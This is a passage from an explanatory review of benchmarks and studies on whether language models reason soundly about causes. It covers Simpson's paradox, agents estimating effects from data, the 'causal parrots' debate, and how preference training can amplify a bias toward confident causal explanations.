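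The high scores with reasoning steps are also weaker evidence of causal reasoning than they look, because each training example states the causal structure of its three events and the test question is about the same three events. A model could remember that umbrella sales and traffic jams share a confounder without working it out. When Wang and colleagues put irrelevant text before the reasoning steps in training, accuracy fell by an average of 16 points with the full steps and 9 points with the gradually dropped ones, which suggests that the skill is fragile in both cases.

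The questions contain no data, so a model that hasn't been trained on them has to rely on causal knowledge, such as whether umbrellas cause traffic jams. A frontier model would probably know this, but the study didn't test one. CausalFlip's results are therefore better evidence about how to train a small model than about whether current assistants reason causally.

### METER: three levels of question about one passage

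CLadder uses different stories for different levels, so a lower score on counterfactuals might reflect harder stories. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *METER*, avoided this by asking one question at each level about each of 4,145 passages. Every question has five options. These are the scores without worked examples in the prompt:

| | Finding the cause | Intervention | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
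| GPT-4o | 87.9% | 78.0% | 67.4% |
| GPT-5 | 93.0% | 82.2% | 72.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.5% | 81.9% | 73.1% |
| People | 95.8% | 92.8% | 91.0% |

Worked examples raised Gemini 3 Pro's counterfactual score to 77.5%, still well below people's scores. Both models predate the GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 results on CLadder, so newer models may have narrowed the gap.

Li and colleagues also guarded against answers from memory. They gave GPT-5 and two other models each pair of events without the passage, and kept a pair only if all three answered that neither event caused the other. A model therefore has to use the passage. But the filter also selects cases in which the passage contradicts GPT-5's earlier answer, and the study didn't filter for the human participants' expectations in the same way, which puts GPT-5 at some disadvantage in the comparison. The filter covers all three levels, though, so it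 doesn't by itself explain why the gap between GPT-5 and people grows from 3 points to 19.

Some of the growth may come from what counts as a supported answer. In half of its errors on counterfactual questions, Gemini 3 Flash chose an option that the passage didn't support. But supported and unsupported answers can be hard to tell apart, even in one of Li and colleagues' own examples. The passage describes a heart patient whose tissue damage increased over four hours while a blocked artery went untreated, and the question is whether earlier detection would have reduced the damage. The expected answer is yes, which assumes that doctors would have treated the blockage once they found it. That assumption is plausible but isn't in the passage.

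METER's lowest level differs from Pearl's because the model must identify the cause of an event, and the passage states or implies that cause. The model can often find it by looking for words such as "causing", and never has to decide whether a correlation justifies a causal claim. One type of wrong option tests something similar, because it is a true detail from the passage that had no effect on the outcome. For instance, a model asked why a car crashed might choose the street where it happened instead of the failure of the brakes. Such details accounted for 46% of Gemini 3 Flash's errors at this level, but it made few errors there, so it mistook an accompanying detail for the cause in only about 4% to 5% of the questions.

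## Can models draw sound causal conclusions from data?

CLadder's questions supply the probabilities a model needs, but someone with a table of patients or sales has to decide which figures to compare. The wrong comparison can reverse the answer. Several newer benchmarks therefore give models data and statistical software, and one lets them run experiments.

### Simpson's paradox

In an invented hospital, 200 patients have the same illness. Half are young and half are old, and 100 of them took a drug.

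| | Took the drug | Did not take the drug |
|---|---|---|
| Young | 64 of 80 recovered (80%) | 18 of 20 recovered (90%) |
| Old | 6 of 20 recovered (30%) | 32 of 80 recovered (40%) |
| All | 70 of 100 recovered (70%) | 50 of 100 recovered (50%) |

Overall, patients who took the drug recovered more often, by 20 percentage points. But among the young they recovered less often, by 10 points, and the same is true among the old. This reversal is Simpson's paradox. It happens here because most of the patients who took the drug were young, and young patients recover more often anyway. Age is a confounder, and adjusting for it in the same way as for the weather in the seaside records gives:

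P(recovery | do(drug)) = 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 30% = 55%

P(recovery | do(no drug)) = 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 40% = 65%

The drug lowers the chance of recovery by 10 points. But as with the crowded beaches, splitting the data would be wrong if the rows recorded something the drug changes, such as blood pressure after treatment. Software can compute either comparison, so the analyst has to know which one answers the question.

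### Answering directly and running code

*Ice Cream Doesn't Cause Drowning* (Du, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents CausalPitfalls, a benchmark of 15 challenges that include Simpson's paradox, selection on a collider, the direction of causation, and whether a result carries over to another population. The benchmark has 75 simulated datasets, each with more than 500 cases. Ten models answered the questions both from the raw data (direct prompting) and by writing a program to analyse the data and then interpreting the output (code assistance).

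Each challenge has five versions of its question. In the Simpson's paradox challenge, the easiest version names the confounder and asks the model to adjust for it, while the hardest asks only whether the treatment affects the outcome. GPT-4o graded the answers. A model gets full marks on this challenge only if it acknowledges the confounder, describes the effect within the subgroups and explains that the overall figure is misleading.

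| Average score | Direct, easiest | Direct, hardest | With code, easiest | With code, hardest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 60.7% | 17.8% | 56.7% | 32.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 38.0% | 7.7% | 57.8% | 19.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 40.3% | 8.3% | 39.7% | 18.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 20.0% | 3.8% | 9.4% | 2.7% |

o4-mini scored highest overall, with 40.7% when answering directly and 43.0% when using code. Code had mixed effects, although a caption in the paper describes substantial gains on every task. With code, Mistral 7B's average fell from 14.4% to 7.7%, and o4-mini's score for working out causal structure fell from 37% to 27%. Some small models wrote programs that failed to run, but giving these models one chance to fix the errors could restore their direct-answer scores.

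GPT-4.1's score on the confounding and selection challenges rose from 17% to 47% when it could use code, so much of its difficulty with the raw data was probably arithmetic. Arithmetic may also have hindered the models that rated useless pills without writing out their working. The drop in scores from the easiest to the hardest questions is more relevant to causal inference, because it suggests that models that could adjust for a named confounder often didn't look for one themselves. But only the easiest questions specify what to report, so models may have lost some marks on the hardest ones for leaving out details the questions didn't ask for.

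The grading is also imprecise. On 150 answers, GPT-4o's marks differed from those of three statistics students by an average of 11% of the maximum mark. That is a lot when most models average below 40%, though errors in opposite directions partly cancel out when marks are averaged.

### A drink's name and a chance pattern

A model's causal knowledge can also override the data. Du and colleagues simulated some datasets in which a drink improved people's health and others in which it harmed them. They presented each dataset twice, once calling the drink "HealthPlus" and once calling it "UltraSugar".

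| Name | True effect | GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthPlus | beneficial | beneficial | beneficial |
| UltraSugar | beneficial | harmful | beneficial |
| HealthPlus | harmful | beneficial | beneficial |
| UltraSugar | harmful | harmful | beneficial |

GPT-4o and Gemini changed their conclusions when the name changed, but never when the data did. It would be reasonable to require stronger evidence that a sugary drink is healthy, but not to let the name decide the answer whatever the data show. The name didn't affect Claude's conclusions, but they didn't follow the data either. Claude may have relied on a misleading raw correlation, since health awareness and lifestyle were confounders, or it may just have tended to answer "beneficial". All three models were right in two of the four cases.

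The other example uses real figures on research grants in the Netherlands. Du and colleagues asked several models whether the figures showed a bias in favour of men. Some models attributed the difference in success rates to gender, and others explained it as Simpson's paradox, with women applying to more competitive fields. The data support neither answer. Women did not apply disproportionately to the competitive fields, and the gaps within fields were small enough to be due to chance after correcting for the number of fields compared. For instance, if 18 of 100 men and 14 of 100 women in a field won grants, the 4-point gap would be smaller than its standard error of about 5 points.

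A careful answer would have left the question open, because a lack of clear evidence for bias doesn't prove that there was none. The models may also have been repeating their training data. The study that published the figures is titled *Gender contributes to personal research funding success in The Netherlands*, which states the conclusion that Du and colleagues mark as wrong.

### Questions that the data cannot answer

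The models in CausalPitfalls date from 2025 or earlier. *CausalDS* (Leban, Saarinen and Sun, 2026) tested twelve agents, including several of the strongest models of 2026. Each agent is a language model that can run commands on a computer without network access. For each task, the agent receives a question, a table of data and a story that describes what affects what. A program generates the data from a hidden causal model, so the true effect is known. In harder tasks, the table replaces important variables with several noisy measurements of each, and a small set of calibration rows gives the true values.

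Some of the questions have no answer because the effect isn't identifiable, meaning that the causal graph and unlimited data on the measured variables would not be enough to calculate it. The agent should abstain from answering these questions.

In one story, a subsidy encourages farmers to irrigate, and irrigation increases soil erosion. How easily water drains through the soil affects both irrigation and erosion, but nobody has measured it, so the agent can't adjust for it. The subsidy is an instrument, meaning that it changes the treatment but affects the outcome only through the treatment. A simplified version with invented numbers shows what an instrument can and can't establish:

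1. A government offers the subsidy to a random half of the farms. Of these, 50% irrigate, compared with 30% of the other farms.
2. Erosion is 0.4 tonnes per hectare higher on average in the half with the offer.
3. If the offer discourages nobody from irrigating, the whole difference comes from the 20% of farms that it persuaded. Irrigation raised erosion on those farms by 0.4 / 0.20 = 2 tonnes per hectare.

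The other 80% of farms would have made the same choice with or without the offer, so the data don't show how irrigation affects them. To apply the 2 tonnes to every farm, we would need a further assumption, for example that irrigation has the same effect everywhere.

CausalDS asks for the average effect on all farms, so the right answer in the irrigation task is that the effect isn't identifiable. GPT-6 Astra gave this answer in all three runs and Claude Fable 5.1 in one. GLM 5.3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash treated the effect as identifiable every time. Claude Opus 4.8 did the same, justifying its answer with the false claim that the story described a linear relationship. Kimi K2.6 worked out the correct argument but then guessed that the question came from a course with a simpler expected answer.

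Leban and colleagues examined the reasoning of six agents on this task. All six recognised that they couldn't adjust for the soil, so they didn't confuse correlation with causation in the usual way. Four went wrong because they expected more from the instrument than it can provide.

### Pass rates and errors in the estimates

CausalDS scores decisions and estimates separately. The pass rate is the share of exact answers that are right, such as whether an effect is positive or whether to abstain. For a numerical estimate, the error is

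|estimate − true effect| / (1 + |true effect|).

Many tasks also require a 95% interval, a range that should contain the true effect 95% of the time. Its score, where lower is better, is

(width + 40 × distance by which the interval misses the true effect) / (1 + |true effect|).

Suppose the true effect is 0.10 and two agents both estimate 0.12. One gives an interval from 0.11 to 0.13, which misses the true effect by 0.01 and scores (0.02 + 0.40) / 1.10 = 0.38. The other gives an interval from 0.04 to 0.20, which contains the true effect and scores 0.16 / 1.10 = 0.15. Lower scores are better, and the wider interval is better here because it reflects how uncertain the estimate is.

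Leban and colleagues set two exams, a "realistic" one of 100 tasks and a hard one of 200 tasks with noisier data. In the table, the abstention score covers tasks where the agent abstained or should have. The last two rows combine the errors of single estimates with the interval scores.

| | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 | GLM 5.3 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass rate, realistic | 96.1% | 68.6% | 72.8% | 73.5% |
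| Pass rate, hard | 90.4% | 85.4% | 73.0% | 83.9% |
| Abstention, realistic | 95.8% | 52.1% | 45.8% | 48.0% |
| Abstention, hard | 99.4% | 84.1% | 67.2% | 83.0% |
| Median error, realistic | 0.084 | 0.103 | 0.080 | 0.149 |
| Median error, hard | 0.155 | 0.125 | 0.121 | 0.140 |
| Error with intervals, realistic | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.49 |
| Error with intervals, hard | 1.48 | 1.22 | 0.99 | 1.26 |

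Astra made the best decisions on both exams, but on the hard one its estimates and intervals were the worst of these four. The abstention scores on the realistic exam are based on only about 16 tasks per run. Fable's results on the two exams aren't directly comparable, because safety refusals lowered its score on the realistic exam, and before drawing up the hard exam Leban and colleagues removed scenes that had triggered a refusal.

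An agent can have a high pass rate and still make large errors, because a correct decision requires less precision than an accurate estimate. An agent that estimates an effect of 0.30 when the true effect is 0.10 is off by a factor of three but still correctly reports that the effect is positive. Measurement noise can make the size of an estimate badly wrong well before it changes the sign. Between the mildest and the most severe noise on the hard exam, Astra's pass rate fell from 100% to 83%, while its median error rose from 0.06 to 0.33. GPT-5.5 had the third-highest pass rate on the realistic exam but came eleventh of twelve overall, because some of its estimates and intervals were far off.

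The error measure also makes mistakes about small effects look minor. The estimate of 0.30 has an error of only 0.20 / 1.10 = 0.18, so a median error of 0.155 doesn't mean estimates were typically within 15.5% of the true effect.

The intervals were often too narrow even when the estimates were good. In one task with a true effect of −0.121, eight leading models came within about 9% of it in every run, but none of their intervals contained it.

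### Choosing which experiments to run

An agent that can experiment doesn't have to rely on adjustment. *ACED* (Chen, Weerasinghe et al., 2026) gives agents a simulated production system, such as a greenhouse or a data centre, whose output has fallen. The agent can change about 25 controls and has 15 experiments to find a fix. It must also explain the cause. A fix counts as working if it achieves at least 90% of the improvement from the best fix found by searching the simulator.

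Correlations in the existing records are often misleading. In one type of system, the correlation has the opposite sign to the effect, as it did when farmers used fertiliser mainly on poor soil. An agent that trusted the records would lower the dose, but trying a higher dose would reveal the true effect.

Chen and colleagues recorded how far each investigation got in 54 systems:

| Share of investigations | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1 Sol | Claude Opus 5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
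|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tested a control that acts on the cause, by itself | 94% | 91% | 59% | 57% |
| Also tested it in the helpful direction | 89% | 87% | 44% | 54% |
| Tried a working fix | 50% | 44% | 39% | 6% |
| Recommended a working fix | 50% | 50% | 39% | 2% |
| Also explained the cause correctly | 41% | 43% | 17% | 2% |

Agents that had tried a working fix recommended it 95% of the time. So they acted on good evidence when they had it, but often failed to collect it. The GPT-6 models usually found a relevant control but missed the right dose or a second control needed for the fix. When a system had two independent causes, Astra repaired it in 6% of attempts, Opus in 2% and Sol in none.

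A simple script that ranked the controls by their correlation with the output and then tested them repaired 51% of the systems, almost as many as the best agent, Astra, which repaired 53% over three runs. Correlation is a reasonable guide to what to test, provided that the conclusion rests on the test results. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the agents, because Chen and colleagues assigned the controls' roles at random, which made knowledge of real greenhouses useless. The agents also had to rely largely on their own notes from one turn to the next. With the full history, Astra both repaired and correctly explained 56% of the systems, up from 41%.

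A second set of tasks specifies the causal question, so the agent mainly has to collect and use the evidence. On these tasks, some agents did ignore good evidence. In runs without a turn limit, agents that had obtained strong evidence answered correctly 91% of the time, but they also gave a third of the wrong answers. Another language model judged whether evidence was strong, and it agreed with a human annotator on 85% of the turns that both assessed.

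### Designing a study

Researchers who evaluate a tax reform usually can't run an experiment, so they look for a comparison that imitates one. *InterveneBench* (Shi, Shi and colleagues, 2026) collected 744 published policy studies and asked models to propose a study design for each, given a description of the policy and its setting but no data or causal graph. The main results cover 74 studies published in 2025, which were less likely to be in the models' training data.

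GPT-5.1 had the highest score, 0.578 out of 1, but it chose the same type of design as the published study only 49.3% of the time. Of the 74 studies, 42 used difference-in-differences, which compares the change over time in places with the policy to the change in places without it. A model that always proposed this design would have matched 57% of the studies.

That is a poor result, but fewer than half of GPT-5.1's designs may have been unsound. Researchers can often study a policy in several valid ways, and the choice depends on which data exist. The benchmark treats the published design as the right answer, so a good alternative loses marks.

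### Adjustment, assumptions and wording

In CausalDS, the leading agents' failures seldom came from adjusting for the wrong variables. All twelve models could read the causal graph from the accompanying story almost perfectly. Of roughly 1,350 reasoning errors, only 14 were wrong choices of what to adjust for, though few tasks asked for that choice directly. When eight leading models made large errors in estimating effects, their initial plan fitted the graph in 94% of cases. In 900 attempts, Astra claimed only twice that it could identify an effect when the data didn't allow it. These results suggest that a capable agent with statistical tools can largely avoid mistaking a correlation for an effect, at least when someone has described all the causes. Real datasets come without such a story, and an agent can't adjust for a confounder it doesn't know about.

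Models more often fail to check assumptions correctly. In 59% of the reasoning errors, the model claimed that an effect was identifiable when it wasn't, and most of these errors involved an instrumental variable. Models were also often too cautious. Some graphs have an unmeasured confounder but still allow the effect to be calculated, because a measured intermediate step carries the whole effect. On 30 hard tasks with this structure, Astra's pass rate was 87% and Fable's 83%, but DeepSeek's was 36% and GLM's 31%, often because they abstained unnecessarily.

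Another assumption is that treated and untreated cases have overlapping values of the confounder. In one task, when cases were divided into ten groups by confounder value, everyone in the lowest five groups received the treatment and nobody in the highest group did. Adjusting for the confounder then means guessing what would have happened to cases with no counterpart in the data. The true effect was 0.42. Simple adjustment formulas gave between 0.34 and 0.41, a more flexible curve gave 0.11, and Claude Opus 4.8 reported 0.41, 0.20 and 0.82 in its three runs. A table of treatment rates by group would have shown the lack of overlap, and to report the result honestly, the model would have had to state that the answer depended on the formula.

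The newer benchmarks provide little evidence about such reports, because the agents mostly submit numbers, labels and lists. CausalDS found that every model it tested gave intervals that were too narrow, which is the numerical equivalent of an overconfident conclusion. The benchmark also tells the agent that it can answer "not identifiable". In Okumura's study of requests for management advice, the prompts didn't suggest that the evidence might be too weak, and the models rarely raised the possibility. Nobody appears to have asked the agents of late 2026 to write that kind of advice from a confounded dataset.

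## What do models learn about causes from text, before any human feedback?

The stories in CausalDS described what affects what. Without such a description, a model has to rely on what it learned from text. A base model could learn causal errors from that text before anyone rates its answers.

Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Cannot Discover Causality, and Should Be Restricted to Non-Decisional Support*, argue that this kind of training is unsuited to finding causes. A language model splits the probability of a text into one factor per word, and each factor depends on all the earlier words:

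P(text) = P(word 1) × P(word 2 | word 1) × P(word 3 | words 1 and 2) × …

A causal graph also splits up a probability, but there each variable depends only on its direct causes. In their example, rain makes the ground wet, and people walk carefully on wet ground:

P(rain, wet, careful) = P(rain) × P(wet | rain) × P(careful | wet)

Once we know the ground is wet, knowing that it rained doesn't help us further predict how people walk, but a language model still takes the word "rain" into account.

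A language model may still be able to represent causes. The first formula holds for any text, and it doesn't stop a model from learning that rain makes no further difference once the ground is wet. But training doesn't require the model to know the direction of causation. P(rain) × P(wet | rain) equals P(wet) × P(rain | wet), so a model could predict both words perfectly without knowing whether rain causes wetness or the reverse. It can learn the direction only from clues in the writing, such as the word "because".

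### Invented events

Joshi, Saparov and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Are Prone to Fallacies in Causal Inference*, tested which clues a model uses to infer causes. To rule out recall, they invented 100 events with names such as "event84" and linked them in a random causal graph. They then used a program to write 40,000 short passages about the events without stating what caused what. Some passages gave the order of events ("event40 happened before event28"). Others stated whether two events happened in the same place, or whether one would have happened without the other.

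They fine-tuned Llama 2, a family of models Meta released in 2023, on 36,000 of these passages. They then compared the probabilities the model assigned to three statements: X causes Y, Y causes X, and neither causes the other. The model names suggest these were base models, not the chat versions, in which case preference training can't explain the results.

In the first experiment, each model saw only passages that mentioned the earlier event first or only passages that mentioned it second. The table shows how often the smallest model correctly chose X as the cause.

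| Wording of the passages | Tested with "X causes Y" | Tested with "Y is caused by X" |
|---|---|---|
| "X preceded Y" | 92.6% | 1.9% |
| "Y followed X" | 0% | 100% |

Both kinds of passage mean the same thing, and so do both test statements, but the model was right only when the test statement mentioned the events in the same order as the passages. Joshi and colleagues call this a position heuristic, meaning that the model treats the event mentioned first as the cause.

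That description fits only half of the results. After training on "X preceded Y", the model favored "X causes Y" in one test and "X is caused by Y" in the other. It showed the same pattern with statements that aren't causal, such as "X is related to Y". The scoring counted only the last event name in each statement, so a model could produce this pattern by learning which name usually followed which, and this one had apparently learned nothing about causes, true or false.

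Larger models, with 13 and 70 billion parameters, did the same. Reversing the order of mention in just 10% of the statements weakened this tendency. To see how much the order varies in ordinary text, Joshi and colleagues looked up 40 familiar causal pairs in the Pile, a public collection of training text. When both terms appeared close together, the cause came first 61% of the time. They take this as support for the heuristic, but the effect came first the other 39% of the time, and that much variation should weaken the heuristic considerably unless individual pairs are much more one-sided.

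The order in which a story presents events can still mislead models about what caused what. *Failure Modes of LLMs for Causal Reasoning on Narratives* (2024) tested models on stories told forwards and backwards, and found that they relied on this order to judge causes. In one chain, an art exhibition leads to a wine tasting, which leads to a charity fundraiser, and the backwards story starts with the fundraiser. The paper conjectures that writing out the causal graph first makes a model reason beyond the order of the story, but that the model relies on the order again when it sees the story alongside the graph.

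### The post hoc fallacy

When Joshi and colleagues randomised the order of mention, the smallest model learned something from what the passages meant. If X happened before Y, then Y can't have caused X, and the model got this right for 77% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. On counterfactuals, it did no better than guessing. When told that Y would not have happened without X, it chose "X causes Y" 29% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing among the three options. The larger models did no better on this task.

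The models also inferred that the earlier event caused the later one, which the order in time doesn't support. This is the post hoc fallacy, from the Latin for "after this, therefore because of this". All three sizes of model chose "X causes Y" more often than the 33% expected from guessing, and the rate rose from the smallest model to the largest.

But 33% is too low a baseline, because a model that correctly ruled out "Y causes X" and guessed between the other two options would choose "X causes Y" half the time. A second version of the test avoids this problem by offering only "X causes Y" and "X does not cause Y". The smallest model chose "X causes Y" for 71% of pairs, which is better evidence of the fallacy.

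The model may not have relied on order in time alone, because X really did cause Y in every pair tested. The program that wrote the passages tended to put causally linked events in the same passage, which may have given the model another genuine clue. Testing the model on unrelated pairs would show whether order alone was enough.

Joshi and colleagues removed the error with further fine-tuning that added explicit statements about some of the pairs, such as "event6 does not cause event8". For pairs without such a statement, the model then chose "no causal relation" more often than "X causes Y". However, order in time doesn't rule out a causal relation, and these pairs had one. A careful answer would have been that the passages don't settle the question, but the test didn't offer that option.

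The results show that base models can learn a causal error from text that never states one. Three model sizes from one 2023 family are too few to show whether the error keeps growing in newer models. The test also didn't let the models reason in writing. A recent reasoning model given "X preceded Y" in a question could point out that this doesn't prove causation. But models don't reason this way while learning to predict text, so newer ones could still learn the same error in training. Repeating the experiment on a current base model would test this.

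### The "causal parrots" dispute

A model that has read that smoking causes cancer doesn't need to infer it. According to Joshi and colleagues, *Causal Reasoning and Large Language Models* (Kıcıman, Ness and colleagues, 2023) found that GPT-4 outperformed existing methods on several causal tasks. One task was to identify which variable is the cause in each of the Tübingen pairs, a set of 108 pairs of variables such as altitude and temperature. Statistical methods use measurements of the two variables, but a language model can answer from their names alone.

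The argument that models gain causal knowledge from text has two premises: text contains many true causal statements, and being told a fact by a reliable source is a way of knowing it. Most people who know that smoking causes cancer, for example, have never studied the data. *Causality in the human niche* (2025) points out that a trusted teacher's description can be as useful as a demonstration or direct experience.

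Zečević, Willig and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Parrots*, accept that text contains causal facts but deny that repeating them amounts to understanding causes. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Observations alone can't determine what causes what without further causal assumptions.
2. Text contains more than observations, because it also states causal facts that people have already worked out.
3. A model trained on text can learn which causal statement usually goes with which question. This is itself a correlation, but between pieces of text.
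4. Whenever a model answers a causal question correctly, it does so only because the fact was in its training text and repeating it reduced its prediction error.

The fourth step is a conjecture, which Zečević and colleagues illustrate with the correlation between chocolate consumption and the number of Nobel laureates. If an article says that wealth explains both, a model only has to repeat this to answer correctly that eating more chocolate would not produce more laureates.

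Zečević and colleagues write that proving the conjecture would require finding the relevant facts in the training text, showing that repeating them is the best answer for the training objective, and showing that models do give those answers. They consider the first two steps infeasible or extremely difficult, so their experiments cover only the third. The results therefore show how often models such as GPT-3 and GPT-4 were right, but not where their answers came from.

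One of those results counts against a literal reading of the conjecture. The researchers invented things with names such as "Quab" and "Blaong", told GPT-4 which caused which, and asked six questions about the resulting causal chains. GPT-4 answered all six correctly. It can't have read what a Quab causes, so it was not just reciting a fact. It may have learned from text that if A causes B and B causes C, then A causes C, and applied that rule to the new words.

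They also question the Tübingen pairs, whose creators don't guarantee that every answer is correct. One pair consists of the week of a measurement and the protein content of cows' milk. But unreliable labels can't explain a high score unless the model has seen the labels, which it may have. *From Pre-training Corpora to Large Language Models* (Feng, Qu and colleagues, 2024) reports that Kıcıman's group gave GPT-4 part of a data table from this collection and found that it could reproduce 61% of the rest.

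Feng and colleagues also cite a finding that GPT-3 and GPT-4 did worse on causal relations between events after January 2022. This fits the parrot argument, but a person who had read no news since then would do worse too.

### Causal statements in the training text

If a model mostly repeats causal facts, its accuracy should depend on how often it has read them. Feng and colleagues could check this because two small models, OLMo and BLOOM, have public training text. "Smoking causes lung cancer" appears 13,652 times in OLMo's training text, and "lung cancer causes smoking" appears 99 times. On average, exact statements of correct causal relations were 12 times as common as incorrect ones. But their examples of incorrect statements reverse cause and effect. A count of causal claims about things that merely correlate would be better evidence of where models learn to make such claims.

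Models were generally more accurate about the relations that appeared more often, but this is only a correlation. People write more about well-established causes, and they also describe the evidence for them and discuss them in different wording. Any of these could help a model. Averaging the scores within a few frequency bands also makes the correlation look stronger than it is for individual relations.

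Feng and colleagues invented 100 causal relations between things with names such as "blaonge", inserted each one into ordinary documents between 0 and 1,000 times, and fine-tuned OLMo on the result. Accuracy rose with the number of repetitions. In a second experiment, they included every correct statement 1,000 times and added reversed or negated versions. The more of these they added, the less often the model's answers affirmed the correct relation. Since the researchers set the frequencies themselves, the results show that repetition affects a model's answers about causes.

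Context also affects models' answers, though. Feng and colleagues tested models on 100 everyday causal relations, first on their own and then in scenarios that made them more or less likely to hold. For example, rain is more likely to cause flooding in a city with poor drainage.

| Share of "yes" answers | No scenario | Favourable scenario | Unfavourable scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87% | 96% | 35% |
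| OLMo | 90% | 95% | 62% |
| BLOOM | 79% | 81% | 70% |

The scenarios may have been easier for GPT-4o to interpret because it wrote them. BLOOM, the only one of these three models without instruction tuning, changed its answers least, but it differs from the others in too many ways for this comparison to isolate the effect of later training.

The evidence supports a limited version of the parrot argument. These small models learned particular causes from explicit statements, and Llama 2 failed to infer unstated causes from counterfactuals. This doesn't show that language models can only recite. The reasoning models that solved most Corr2Cause puzzles had no causal facts to recall about variables named A, B and C, although they were given instructions for solving the puzzles.

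### Knowing how common things are

As the seaside example showed, a model that knows the right confounder still goes wrong if it has the frequencies wrong. Wrong frequencies can also hide the confounding altogether. If X has no effect on Y, and Z is the only common cause, the observed difference in Y is

P(Y | X) − P(Y | no X) = [P(Z | X) − P(Z | no X)] × [P(Y | Z) − P(Y | no Z)].

In the seaside records, where Z is hot weather, this gives (80% − 20%) × (20% − 5%) = 9 percentage points, which is the whole difference between the drowning rates of 17% and 8%. If a model treated hot days as equally common in both groups, the first bracket would be zero. The model would then have no basis for attributing the difference to the weather, and might attribute all 9 points to ice cream.

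*Epidemiology of Large Language Models* tested whether models have learned such frequencies. Its 169 tasks use ten sources of data on the United States and cover subjects such as diabetes, drug use and home ownership. One question is how likely it is that a 16-year-old has ever used marijuana. A score of 100 means the model's answers are statistically indistinguishable from the real figures, and 0 means they are no better than a crude guess, such as giving every answer the same probability.

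When asked directly for probabilities, the best models averaged a score of 41 on groups defined by one characteristic, such as age, and 33 on groups defined by two to five. GPT-4.1 and OpenAI's o4-mini, the strongest models tested, did better than the open models on a selection of the harder tasks. But neither clearly beat 46, the score on these tasks from giving the national average for every group.

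These scores may understate how well the models could spot a confounder. Suppose that two groups are equally large, and that 5% of the young and 20% of the old have an illness. A model that guesses 20% and 50% is off by 22.5 points on average. That is worse than guessing 0% for everyone, which is off by 12.5 points, so the model scores 0. Guessing the average of 12.5% for both groups is off by only 7.5 points and scores

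100 × (1 − 7.5 / 12.5) = 40.

Yet the first model has learned that the illness is more common among old people, which is the kind of information that reveals a confounder and is missing from the second guess. A better test for this purpose would score the differences between groups separately from the overall level.

The benchmark also compared base models with their instruction-tuned versions in five families, using the 94 harder tasks. In every family, the tuned version did at least as well as the base model overall, although it did worse on some individual tasks. The base models therefore already had poor knowledge of frequencies.

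Learning to predict text that reflected real-world rates didn't reliably teach Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B those rates. In one experiment, a model wrote 2,500 short life stories from each of two health surveys, so that illnesses and drug use appeared in roughly their true proportions. After Llama and Mistral were fine-tuned on the stories, some scores improved and others fell. To learn a rate from such stories, a model has to combine many individual cases, and 2,500 stories include few examples of any narrowly defined group. A larger collection might work better.

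## Do human raters and reward models favour a confident causal explanation?

Base models already make some causal errors, so human raters can't be the only source of them. Preference training could still make the errors more common. The argument that it does has four steps:

1. Raters often can't check whether a causal claim is sound.
2. When they compare a causal explanation with a cautious answer, they tend to pick the explanation because it is more satisfying.
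3. The reward model learns to score causal explanations higher.
4. Training on those scores turns a slight preference into a strong habit.

The fourth step is mostly mathematics. The other three are claims about how people and reward models behave, so they need evidence.

### How a slight preference becomes a habit

Reward models usually rely on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons. It gives every answer a reward r and assumes that only the gap between two rewards matters:

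P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

Suppose raters compare two answers about the firms that hold fewer meetings since they adopted AI agents. One answer explains how the agents cut the meetings, and the other says the figures can't show this. In this invented case, raters choose the causal answer 60 times in 100. The formula then gives

r(causal) − r(cautious) = ln(60/40) = 0.405.

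RLHF adjusts the language model to maximise

average reward − β × drift.

Drift measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from those of the starting model (it is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two), and β sets the price of moving. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, give the known solution. The best model under this objective answers prompt x with y with probability

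P(y | x) = P₀(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where P₀ is the starting model and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. With only two possible answers, Z cancels out of the odds:

final odds = starting odds × exp(0.405/β) = starting odds × 1.5^(1/β).

If the model starts at even odds and β is 1, the final odds are 1.5 to 1, so it gives the causal answer 60% of the time. If β is 0.1 instead, the final odds are 1.5^10 to 1, or about 58 to 1, so it gives the causal answer 98% of the time. The next table, which sets the reward for the cautious answer to 0, shows why.

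| Share of causal answers | Average reward | Drift | Reward − 1 × drift | Reward − 0.1 × drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.203 | 0 | 0.203 | 0.203 |
| 60% | 0.243 | 0.020 | **0.223** | 0.241 |
| 98% | 0.397 | 0.595 | −0.198 | **0.338** |
| 100% | 0.405 | 0.693 | −0.288 | 0.336 |

When training penalizes drift heavily, the model gives each answer as often as raters chose it, but when the penalty is light, it almost never gives the answer that 40% of raters chose.

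Training also amplifies much smaller preferences. With β at 0.1, a 52–48 split in favour of the causal answer raises the model's probability of giving it from 50% to 69%. If raters preferred the cautious answer 60–40, training would lower that probability from 50% to 2%. With a 60–40 preference for the causal answer, a model that initially gave it only 10% of the time would end at 86%, compared with 98% for a model that started at 50%.

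DPO gives the same result. It treats β × ln(P(y | x)/P₀(y | x)) as the reward and fits the Bradley–Terry formula to the raters' choices directly. For a 60–40 split, the fit is best when the log-odds have moved by 0.405/β.

These figures describe an optimum that a real training run may not reach. The effect of β also depends on the scale of the rewards, because doubling every reward is equivalent to halving β.

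### Explanations that a judge cannot check

A rater who has the figures and understands confounding can see that they don't prove that AI agents reduce meetings, even without knowing whether the agents do. The first step of the argument is therefore more convincing for questions without data, such as "Why do firms with AI agents hold fewer meetings?", where a rater would have to look up the research.

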